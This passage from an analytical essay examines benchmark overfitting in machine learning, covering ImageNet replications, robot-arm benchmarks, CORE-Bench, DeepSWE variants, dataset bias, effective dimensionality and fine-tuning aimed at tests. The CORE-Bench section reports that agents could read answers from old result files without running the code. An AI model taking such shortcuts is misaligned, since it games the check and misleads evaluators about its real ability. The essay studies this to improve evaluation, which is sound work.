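Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle and model-similarity studies, argues from such evidence that model rankings replicate surprisingly well, whereas accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

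One of his examples, *ImageNot* (2024), goes further than rebuilding a test. It presents a dataset as large as ImageNet but designed to contrast with it, with arbitrary, unrelated categories and noisy pictures from the web. When researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the designs were not overfitted to ImageNet's pictures. The result doesn't extend to classifiers already trained on ImageNet, because they have no way to name ImageNot's categories.

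A ranking is also more stable when the scores in it are further apart. The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNet ranged in accuracy from about 21% to 83%, and a harder test is unlikely to put AlexNet ahead of PNASNet. Places changed near the top, where PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test after rounding. A hospital also cannot learn from a ranking whether the best system is good enough to use.

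Hardt does not extend his claim to suites for language models. Some models have had more practice for a given test than others, so a worse model may score higher because it prepared more. In suites with many tasks, adding weak models can change the order of the top models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) describes contradictory rankings even on benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarized Hardt's view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

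### New task sequences and new block positions for robots

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) separates sample overfitting from distribution overfitting in popular benchmarks where a simulated robot arm moves objects. The team chose not to check whether the same systems do well on several benchmarks, because researchers pick which benchmarks to report and tune their systems on those. As a result, nearly every new paper claims the best result on all the benchmarks it reports.

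One of the benchmarks, CALVIN, gives the robot chains of five instructions at a table with coloured blocks. The score is the average number of tasks it completes per chain, from 0 to 5. Jiang and colleagues first drew two new sets of task sequences with the benchmark's own generator. The scores of three systems changed by at most 0.11, which is within the noise, so they showed no clear sign of sample overfitting.

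Jiang and colleagues then changed where the blocks start. In the training data the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but in the official test they always start in the same places. They drew new starting positions from the training range and kept everything else the same.

| System | Change in tasks completed | Change in share of chains completed |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | −1.03 | −25.0 points |
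| GR-1 | −0.75 | −13.5 points |
| RoboFlamingo | −0.50 | −6.4 points |

X-VLA, the most recent of the three, fell from 4.17 to 3.14. Jiang and colleagues interpret the pattern as overfitting to the narrow conditions of the official test, with later systems affected more.

As a control, the new CALVIN positions stayed within the training range, so they were no more unfamiliar than the old ones. Earlier audits of another benchmark, LIBERO, had changed its scenes in ways that the training data did not cover, so a lower score could simply mean that a system handled unfamiliar scenes badly. The new CALVIN positions could still be harder than the old ones, for example because one block hides another from the camera.

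The scoring rule makes systems harder to compare. One failure ends a chain, so a small loss of reliability makes a good system miss more additional tasks than a weaker one. As a rough check, suppose a system has the same chance p of completing each task. Its expected score is then p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵. X-VLA's fall corresponds to a drop in p from about 94% to 85%. If RoboFlamingo started from its published score of 2.48, its p fell from about 77% to 71%.

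By this estimate X-VLA still lost slightly more, and its failure rate more than doubled, while RoboFlamingo's rose by about a third. The opposite happened on the new CIFAR-10 test, where the strongest systems lost the fewest points. Greater difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the losses very well, though three systems are too few to establish a trend. A scripted program that knows exactly where each block is would be a useful further control. If it did equally well from the old and new positions, the new ones would not be physically harder.

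Jiang and colleagues also altered a block-stacking task from SimplerEnv, a benchmark that simulates real robot set-ups. All their changes were about as common in the training data as the official conditions. The performance of two weaker systems fell most when the instruction was to put the yellow block on the green one instead of the reverse. Two stronger systems could follow the reversed instruction but did much worse when the target block rested on another block instead of on the table. The benchmark has a single fixed camera, which makes height hard to judge, so the stronger systems may have learned to act as if every block lies on the table. Because the researchers changed one feature at a time, they could identify a probable cause of the drop in performance as well as detect it.

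The results on LIBERO show how much a test with fresh starting conditions can miss. New conditions from the official generator changed the success rates of three systems by less than one percentage point, over 10,000 runs for each system. But Jiang and colleagues also built a small model that could not read and gave it a code for each task instead of the written instruction, which was possible because the instructions come from a fixed public list. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four parts, and within a point of the best published result on three of them. New instructions would expose such a model, but new starting positions would not, since it can still look up each task by its code.

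### CORE-Bench corrected and moved to other fields

A new version of a test can also correct the original. CORE-Bench gives an AI agent the code and data behind a published study and asks it to reproduce the results. By 2026 the best agents scored close to 100% on the 45 tasks at the hardest level. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* whether those scores were real.

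One risk was that agents would be tuned to a fixed set of tasks, which Nadgir and colleagues call benchmark-specific adaptation. Another was that the tasks themselves were flawed. The researchers studied records of what agents had done and found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 that allowed shortcuts. For instance, an agent could sometimes read the answer in a file of old results without running the code.

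They fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones made in the same way. The resulting version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks. They also assembled 19 tasks mainly from fields that the original did not cover, including ten from engineering, five from physics and two from economics. They ran 12 configurations of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, on both sets. The results for five models at the same reasoning setting were:

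| Model | CORE-Bench v1.1 | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 89.5% |

The 12 configurations averaged 94.0% on v1.1 and 90.8% in the other fields, a difference of less than one task in 19. Scores therefore stayed high both after the removal of known shortcuts and in the other fields.

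The three older models did better in the new fields and the two newer ones did worse, which is the pattern overfitting would produce, but 19 tasks are too few to detect a modest benchmark-specific gain. One task is worth 5.3 points, and the 95% interval for a score of 89.5% runs from 68.6% to 97.1%. GPT-5.4 also completed all 19 tasks at its highest reasoning setting. Scores near the maximum leave little room for a benchmark-specific gain to show.

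The choice of tasks may also have made the new suite easier. The researchers removed five of the last 24 tasks after examining cases in which the Codex agents had failed. Removing those tasks was right if they were faulty, but such a review is more likely to catch faults that make an agent fail than faults that let it pass, so the remaining tasks may favour the agents slightly. A second team could check this by reviewing every task without knowing which ones the agents had failed.

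The comparison across fields leaves out the agents most likely to be adapted to CORE-Bench. CORE-Agent, a harness built for the benchmark, scored 100% on v1.1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but only 51.3% with GPT-5.4. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% at the same reasoning setting. Running CORE-Agent with Opus 4.6 on the finished suite of other fields would test benchmark-specific adaptation better than running a general coding tool.

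### Small changes to familiar coding tasks

A test can become familiar within months. The company Datacurve built its benchmark DeepSWE with precautions against contamination. According to Epoch AI, its 113 programming tasks concern 91 open-source projects in five languages, but Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to those projects. A separate program checks each solution's behaviour, and the agents work without internet access. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that by June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced an older coding benchmark with DeepSWE in its indices, which gave developers a strong reason to do well on DeepSWE.

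On October 20, 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which alters 89 of DeepSWE's tasks. Each has different requirements or starting code, with a new reference solution and checks to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. An agent that understands the task should adapt easily, but one that has learned to produce a familiar solution may overlook the change.

Lo and Lo found that such changes sharply reduced the scores of many agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models in the same harness:

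| Version of the 89 tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Altered | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop in points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

The replication used four attempts at each original task but only two at each altered one, which makes the score on the altered tasks less precise but does not bias it. Kimi lost 2.5 points more than DeepSeek, a difference of about two tasks, so the results do not show that either model is more overfitted.

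*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. The drops are consistent with that, but the replication does not control for difficulty. Using lowercase filenames is easy for a model that can complete most of DeepSWE, but any extra requirement adds a chance of error. Changes to the starting code could make a task considerably harder.

Skilled programmers could attempt both versions, with different people on each version of a task so that nobody has practised on the other. Another control would be to alter new, unpublished tasks from Datacurve or another source in the same ways and run the models on both forms. If the changes also lowered the two models' scores by 10 points on these tasks, familiarity could account for only 3.3 and 5.8 points of their drops on DeepSWE. If the changes didn't lower their scores on the unpublished tasks, familiarity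 would probably account for nearly the whole drop.

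## Comparisons of systems across different datasets

New versions of an old test mostly keep its quirks, so researchers also compare systems on different datasets for the same task. They can test a trained model on another dataset without changing the model, train it further on that dataset first, or train a new model with the same design from scratch. More retraining makes it easier for a model to learn the new dataset's quirks, so a model with a sound design may still fail without retraining.

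### Car recognisers in other people's photographs

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple program on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 popular image collections, then had it guess which collection new pictures came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing, partly because the collections had different purposes, such as showing street scenes or single objects. But when they cut out only the cars from five collections, a program could still name the source 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The car pictures differed between collections in ways such as viewpoint and type of car. Caltech 101 mostly showed cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

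They then trained a separate car recogniser on each of six collections and tested each one on all six. Each test used 50 pictures with a car and 1,000 without. The score, average precision, is 100 if the recogniser ranks every car picture above all the others, and about 5 if it ranks the pictures at random.

| Trained on | Score on the same collection | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
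| Caltech 101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

A single row can mislead because some collections are easier than others. When the task was to find people instead of cars, the PASCAL recogniser scored 20.7 on its own collection and 27.1 on the others. The bottom row avoids this problem because each collection counts equally as a test in both averages. On average, the recognisers lost about half their score when tested on pictures from a different collection.

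The recognisers learned these habits from their training pictures. Torralba and Efros used standard methods and did not tune them on the test pictures, so the experiment shows how much a system could gain from a collection's habits, but not how far researchers had already exploited them. They discussed that danger separately as "creeping overfitting", in which algorithms gradually adapt to the peculiarities of a popular dataset, and cited a 2006 paper by Jean Ponce and colleagues. They suggested changing the dataset regularly, or withholding the test set and limiting how often each team can use it.

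They also thought that better algorithms could not remove the whole drop. If the only cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

In 2011 almost nobody published tests across datasets, and Torralba and Efros later used their project page to list the few papers that did. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) looks back on the larger and more varied datasets that followed. It notes that over the same period neural networks also became much better at discovering patterns in data, including bias.

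### ImageNet progress on other images

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 ImageNet-trained networks on 12 other image datasets to see whether those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better there. When they trained the networks further on each new dataset, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new datasets was 0.96. When they used the networks unchanged, only to extract image features, it was 0.99. A correlation of 1 would mean that the results lie exactly on a rising straight line.

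They also found that several common training techniques slightly raised accuracy on ImageNet but made the extracted features much worse for use on other datasets. A researcher who looked only at the ImageNet ranking would have adopted these techniques.

Five years later, Kornblith helped show that the earlier finding had limits. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 networks on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes. They carefully tuned each network's training, then fitted a line through the results of the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope shows how much performance on the practical task improves as ImageNet accuracy rises.

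| Task | Gain for every 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points |
| Naming animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

(The tasks have different scoring rules, all on a scale from 0 to 100.)

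Better ImageNet networks had almost no room to improve on the satellite images, because every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5% on them. This does not explain the result for eye damage, where the networks did have room to improve. The winning entry in a public contest on that task scored 93.6. Fang and colleagues raised their own networks' scores by at least three points with larger images, extra training data and more varied distortions of the training pictures. Even then, a better ImageNet design did not help, as the deeper ResNet-152 reached 89.0 and ResNet-50 reached 89.6.

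The two studies are compatible because their datasets came from different sources. All 12 of Kornblith's datasets contained pictures from the web, which the compilers often found by searching Flickr or Google, much as ImageNet's compilers had. Their subjects included food, birds and cars, but people had taken and posted the pictures for similar reasons. The practical datasets contained images from microscopes, clinics, farms, satellites and wildlife cameras.

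Fang and colleagues checked whether the number of categories or the size of the training sets could explain the difference. Their datasets had only two to 28 categories, but CIFAR-10 has only ten, and accuracy on it still rose with ImageNet accuracy in their own set-up. Their training sets were about as large as those in the earlier study. The source of the pictures is therefore the best explanation available, but it is incomplete, because microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet and yet showed the largest gain of the six datasets.

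The result also depends on which networks are compared. Over the full range, which starts with AlexNet at 57% on ImageNet, networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on the practical tasks, but the trend was weaker among networks above 70%. Progress on ImageNet seems to have helped on almost all the tasks at first, but later mainly on those with pictures from the web.

This need not be overfitting, because diagnosing a leaf disease may require abilities that ImageNet doesn't test, but it is still a warning about multi-dataset evaluation. Networks ranked almost the same on the first 12 datasets as on ImageNet, yet that agreement was a poor guide to their rankings on four of the next six. For five of those six practical datasets, a network's average score on the other five helped predict its score, even after allowing for its ImageNet accuracy. Researchers would therefore have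 learned more by adding a few practical datasets to the 12 than by adding another 12 from the web.

### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets in activity recognition

*HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether researchers have overfitted the datasets they usually report. It covers programs that use motion sensors in a phone, watch or similar device to work out what a person is doing, such as walking or climbing stairs.

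Burzer and colleagues collected 16 neural-network designs from papers published between 2015 and 2026, added three older methods, and ran all 19 on 29 public datasets. They trained every system from scratch on each dataset, with the same training settings for all the neural networks, and tested it on data from people who were not in the training data. They also recorded which of the 29 datasets each network design's original paper had used. Thirteen of the 16 papers used the Opportunity dataset and 11 used PAMAP2, while 14 of the 29 datasets appeared in none of the papers.

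A design that researchers had fitted to the datasets in its own paper should beat its rivals by more on those datasets than on others. Raw scores cannot show this because the datasets in the designs' own papers were much easier on average, so almost every design would score higher on them even without fitting. Burzer and colleagues therefore subtracted the median system's score on each dataset from each design's score. A design that scores 80 where the median is 77 gets +3, and so does one that scores 50 where the median is 47.

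By this measure, with three-second stretches of sensor data, eight designs did better on the datasets in their own papers and eight did worse. With two-second stretches, six did better and ten did worse. Excluding Opportunity and PAMAP2 did not reveal an advantage on the other datasets. Ten designs still had at least one dataset from their own papers, and five of them did better on those datasets while five did worse.

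Burzer and colleagues also compared the ranking on the 15 reported datasets with the ranking on the 14 unreported ones, using a measure called Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it was 0.80, which means that about 154 of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 systems were in the same order on both groups of datasets and about 17 were reversed. The eight leading designs were also the top eight on the unreported datasets.

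Any two groups of datasets will produce somewhat different rankings, so the tau of 0.80 should be compared with the tau for random groups. When Burzer and colleagues split the 29 datasets at random into groups of the same sizes, the median tau was 0.77. The rankings from the familiar and unfamiliar datasets therefore agreed about as well as those from two random groups. If individual designs had substantially overfit to the familiar datasets, the agreement should have been lower.

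Burzer and colleagues say that their comparison can neither establish nor rule out overfitting, for two reasons. Researchers may have tuned their designs on datasets that they never reported. All 29 datasets in the comparison are also public, and all but the newest had at least 30 citations.

Overfitting shared by most designs would also be hard to see. Suppose that fitting the quirks of Opportunity had added five points to the scores of all 13 designs whose papers used it. The median system would probably be one of those designs, so subtracting its score would remove the five points from all of them. Giving every design the same training settings also removed any gain that came from tuning the settings to a particular dataset, so the results are evidence about the designs and not about the scores in the original papers.

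The results are also weak evidence about large language models. The largest network tested has about three million parameters, and the study trained every network from scratch on each dataset, so none could have learned the test answers in earlier training.

CNN-HAR, which dates from 2015 and is the oldest of the 16 designs, performed best overall. Seven others came within 2.5 points of its average score. A decade of published improvements had not produced a clearly more accurate design, at least under these training settings. The designs showed no advantage on familiar datasets, so overfitting to those datasets is not the obvious reason. Burzer and colleagues put more weight on how few datasets most papers had used.

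### How many datasets a stable ranking needs

They measured this by repeatedly drawing two separate groups of datasets and comparing how the methods ranked on each. They left out the two weakest methods, which rank near the bottom on almost every dataset and would have made the rankings look more alike.

| Datasets in each group | Median tau | Pairs of systems that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 40% |
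| 2 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 19% |
| 14 | 0.68 | 16% |

A ranking from one dataset is not much better than a coin toss at predicting which of two systems will do better on another. Burzer and colleagues suggest using at least about ten datasets, although agreement was still rising at 14. Ten of the 16 papers had reported results on fewer than four of the suite's datasets.

Some differences in ranking across datasets reflect real strengths. A random forest, a classical method that combines many decision trees, had an average rank of 13.1 on datasets with fewer than nine sensor channels and 6.1 on those with nine or more. (A sensor that measures acceleration in three directions has three channels.) A researcher who tested only on devices with many channels would conclude that the method is nearly as good as the best network, which is true for those devices. A system that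 does well on some datasets and badly on others may have overfitted to the first group, or it may just be better suited to them.

### Counting the independent tests in a suite

Networks ranked in nearly the same order on each of Kornblith's 12 datasets. Effective dimensionality quantifies this redundancy by estimating how many independent measurements a suite contains, given how strongly its scores vary together.

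Start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then look for the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The variance of that sum is λ₁. Next, among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with this one, find the one on which the models differ most. Its variance is λ₂. Continuing in this way gives as many λs as there are benchmarks. (In the language of matrices, they are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.) If λ₁ is much larger than the rest, most of the differences between models lie along a single scale. The formula is

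effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For six unrelated benchmarks, every λ is 1 and the result is 36/6 = 6. For six copies of one benchmark, λ₁ is 6 and the others are 0, so the result is 36/36 = 1. Now suppose that every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7:

1. λ₁ = 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5.
2. The other five λs are each 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
3. The sum of the λs is 6, and its square is 36.
4. The sum of their squares is 4.5² + 5 × 0.3² = 20.7.
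5. The effective dimensionality is 36/20.7, or about 1.7.

If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the formula simplifies to k / (1 + (k − 1)r²). As k grows, this approaches 1/r², so adding more benchmarks of the same kind soon helps very little.

| Correlation between benchmarks | 6 benchmarks | 50 benchmarks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 9.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
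| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the measure to 22 benchmarks and suites. One was the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which replaced the original tests with six harder ones: IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), BBH (assorted reasoning problems), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (advanced science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro. Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Sha and Zhao did not rescale the scores first, so benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more. Even so, the result is close to the example with correlations of 0.7, with the largest λ making up 75.6% of the total, compared with 75% there.

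BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, the test least like the others, changed it by 0.30.

Variety of subject matter does not guarantee independent scores. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, but the 14 subject scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1. In an experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, 100 tasks that used a single software library gave about 18, and 100 tasks spread over seven libraries gave about 19. (Sha and Zhao warn that such figures for individual pass-or-fail tasks are much too high in absolute terms, because chance successes and failures look like extra dimensions.)

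Tests of AI agents show a similar concentration. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers more than 50 agent benchmarks, reports that the largest component accounts for 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores. This implies an effective dimensionality between about 1.8 and 2.2, however the remaining 32.9% is divided. Both figures come from only 16 systems, so a few unusual agents could change them.

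Effective dimensionality also depends on which models are in the table. If toddlers and adults take a running test and a reading test, the two sets of scores will agree almost perfectly, even though the skills have little in common. The Open LLM Leaderboard similarly mixed very small models with much larger ones. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and looked at 500 at a time, the effective dimensionality was 2.65 among the weakest, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. A value of 1.7 therefore describes how the listed models differed, not how many abilities the six tests require.

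### Why scores rise and fall together

Suppose that scores on six benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7 because of one common cause. That cause then accounts for 70% of the variance in each score, and the other 30% is particular to each benchmark. These percentages are the same whatever the cause is.

High scores on six datasets may come from a shared ability, since a model that reasons better will do better on science questions, mathematics and long stories. In that case the six scores are good evidence of competence, as the argument for testing on many datasets requires.

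A shared format could produce the same correlations. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and the leaderboard also scores BBH by having the model choose among listed answers. A model that is good at choosing from a list has an advantage on both. IFEval requires free text and is the test least like the others, which fits this explanation. But following instructions about length or layout may be a different ability from answering hard questions, so the pattern does not establish that format causes the correlations.

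The common cause may also be preparation for the tests. A developer who wants a high average has a reason to prepare a model for all six benchmarks. If some developers prepare much more than others, these differences will move all six scores up or down together. Training on the tested tasks can have this effect even if no test questions leak into the training data.

High scores on many datasets are evidence against overfitting only if they come from an ability that all the datasets test. If six datasets share a format, one trick can produce high scores on all of them, and so can one training campaign that prepares a system for all six. Sha and Zhao give a related warning that two tests with closely matching results may measure different abilities that happen to go together in current models.

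Low correlations between benchmarks do not guarantee protection against overfitting either. If one developer prepares only for MATH and another only for MuSR, the correlation between the two scores will fall and the effective dimensionality will rise. In a group of 188 mostly well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, whereas across all 4,576 models it was about +0.5. They attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. But size did not explain the negative correlation within the smaller group, and they suspect that how developers trained those models, or how the group was selected, contributed to it.

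Two closely correlated tests can be better than two loosely correlated ones for catching a trick that raises only one score. With a correlation of 0.96, one score predicts the other with a typical error of √(1 − 0.96²), or 0.28 standard deviations. A trick that raises only one score by a standard deviation then shifts it by 3.6 times the typical error, which is easy to spot. With a correlation of 0.7, the typical error is 0.71 standard deviations, and the same trick is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. An organiser who removes MMLU-Pro because it duplicates BBH saves computing time but loses this check. The check fails if the developer has prepared for both tests.

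A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Asking the same questions without listed answers would test whether format affects the results. To test for the effect of preparation, the researcher could compare the models on tests that appeared only after the models were released. If the models keep roughly the same ranking and score gaps, shared ability becomes the more likely explanation.

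### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

A suite of less similar tasks would provide more independent tests but rank systems less reliably. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compared a suite to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In their measure, diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. They then asked how much the overall ranking can change when the order of the models on each task stays the same.

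In a suite that ranks models by average score, one such change is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task towards the level of guessing without, on average, changing their order. Here is an invented example with two models, where task 1 consists of yes/no questions:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Task 1, half of answers random | New average |
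|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 76 | 73 | 60 | 68 |

A is still better on task 1 and B on task 2, but B now leads overall. The random answers halved A's lead on task 1, which has the same effect as halving that task's weight. If A had been ahead on both tasks, no such change could have put B ahead overall.

Suites that rank models by how often they beat other models have a different weakness, which is that adding a new model can change the order of the old ones. This problem is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, two leading models are tied with ten wins each over nine tasks. A new model then loses to one of them on all nine tasks but to the other on only six. This breaks the tie, 19 wins to 16, although the two leaders' results against each other have not changed.

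Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes they could find in seven suites that use averages and 11 that use wins. Three of the seven show the pattern:

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

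The correlation between diversity and the share of swapped pairs was 0.96 for suites that use averages and 0.61 for suites that use wins. These are worst cases, since the search could randomize up to about 99% of a task's answers. But even when at least half of the answers in every task had to stay intact, the search could move one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard by 45% of the length of the ranking.

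High diversity is not always good, because disagreement between tasks may be partly noise. A suite of purely random scores would have the highest diversity of all. The figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard covers only the top 100 models, which were so close together that small chance differences could easily change their order. This also helps to explain why the first version looked so diverse, while the second had an effective dimensionality of only 1.7 over thousands of models of very different quality.

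Low effective dimensionality also does not guarantee a stable winner. When Sha and Zhao gave the six tests of the second version random weights, the model that led under equal weights lost first place 38% of the time. That model ranked 441st in mathematics.

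## Experiments that train models towards the tests

A company that spends more on a new model usually makes it more capable and also prepares it better for well-known tests. Both changes raise its scores on those tests, and researchers cannot separate their effects by comparing released models. They can instead test one model before and after changing only its training, or give many models the same preparation and see which differences in their scores remain.

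### Fine-tuning for one coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in 12 Python projects. For each problem, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of checks. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained for this benchmark also get better at other programming. Nearly half of the benchmark's problems come from one project, Django, so they built three more tests from Django's code: writing a missing section of a program from its description, completing a half-written section, and repairing a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, as a test less similar to SWE-bench Verified.

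They ran these tests on seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned for SWE-bench. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. They also fine-tuned models themselves on one Django task at a time. The table shows changes in percentage points for seven versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

| Version and its target | On target | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
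|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM (SWE-bench) | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE (SWE-bench) | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM (SWE-bench) | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-Agent (SWE-bench) | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| Own fine-tune (writing) | +7.0 | target | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| Own fine-tune (completing) | +14.5 | +2.0 | target | −22.8 | −2.9 |
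| Own fine-tune (repairing) | +8.9 | +5.0 | −3.4 | target | −2.6 |

All seven public models had gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench, but 18 of their 28 results on the other tests were worse than the original model's. Two of the seven sometimes ignored the required answer format, which probably explains the largest losses. Among the other five, 11 results were worse and nine were better, so the training seems to have had little overall effect on the other tests. Each Django test had 359 tasks and the models attempted each task once, so changes of two or three points may be due to chance.

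Six of the seven models got worse at repairing code, although SWE-bench seems to require a similar skill. This is possibly because they had learned to work as agents, with tools for searching and editing files, and Shibaev and colleagues tested them without any. The SWE-bench scores come from the original developers, who used such tools. Some skills may therefore have carried over without showing up in these tests.

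Testing on several datasets worked well here, because it showed that a gain of about 30 points was mostly specific to one benchmark. But the developers had targeted only that benchmark.

### Training on copies of the questions

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split each of the benchmarks MuSR, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short programming exercises) in half. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on copies of one half and tested it on both halves. Some copies were exact, while others posed the same problem in a different form.

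| Benchmark | Kind of copy | Change on the copied half | Change on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact or reworded | about +20 points | about +20 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| MBPP | Exact | +17 | +9 |
| MBPP | Reworded | +2 | +7 |

Memorised answers cannot explain the gains on the other half of the questions. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, which suggests distribution overfitting. A fresh test set would not detect most of this effect. On MuSR, for example, the benchmark-specific gain is about zero when measured against the other half, but about 20 points against the related benchmark.

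Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the related benchmarks were imperfect controls. The one for MuSR was a set of detective mysteries on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, so it may have been too hard to show an improvement. The one for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions. The training answers also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may have learned a useful method for such puzzles as well as patterns specific to the benchmark.

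Training on copies of half a benchmark exposes a model to many more copies than it would normally get by accident. The researchers therefore repeated the MuSR experiment with about four reworded copies in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores on questions without copies still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models.

### One kind of preparation, many benchmarks

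Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of preparation that helps on many benchmarks, such as practice with a question format. They tested 56 base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models were released by mid-2024 and had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those trained after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than the older ones.

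The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

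As a check, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the same material. The copies then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. Further training of both the copies and the originals removed that lead too.

They also changed the question format. In the multiple-choice format, a model is given all the options and picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, it is given only the question, and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability of coming next. The table shows the gap between newer and older models, in points.

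| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
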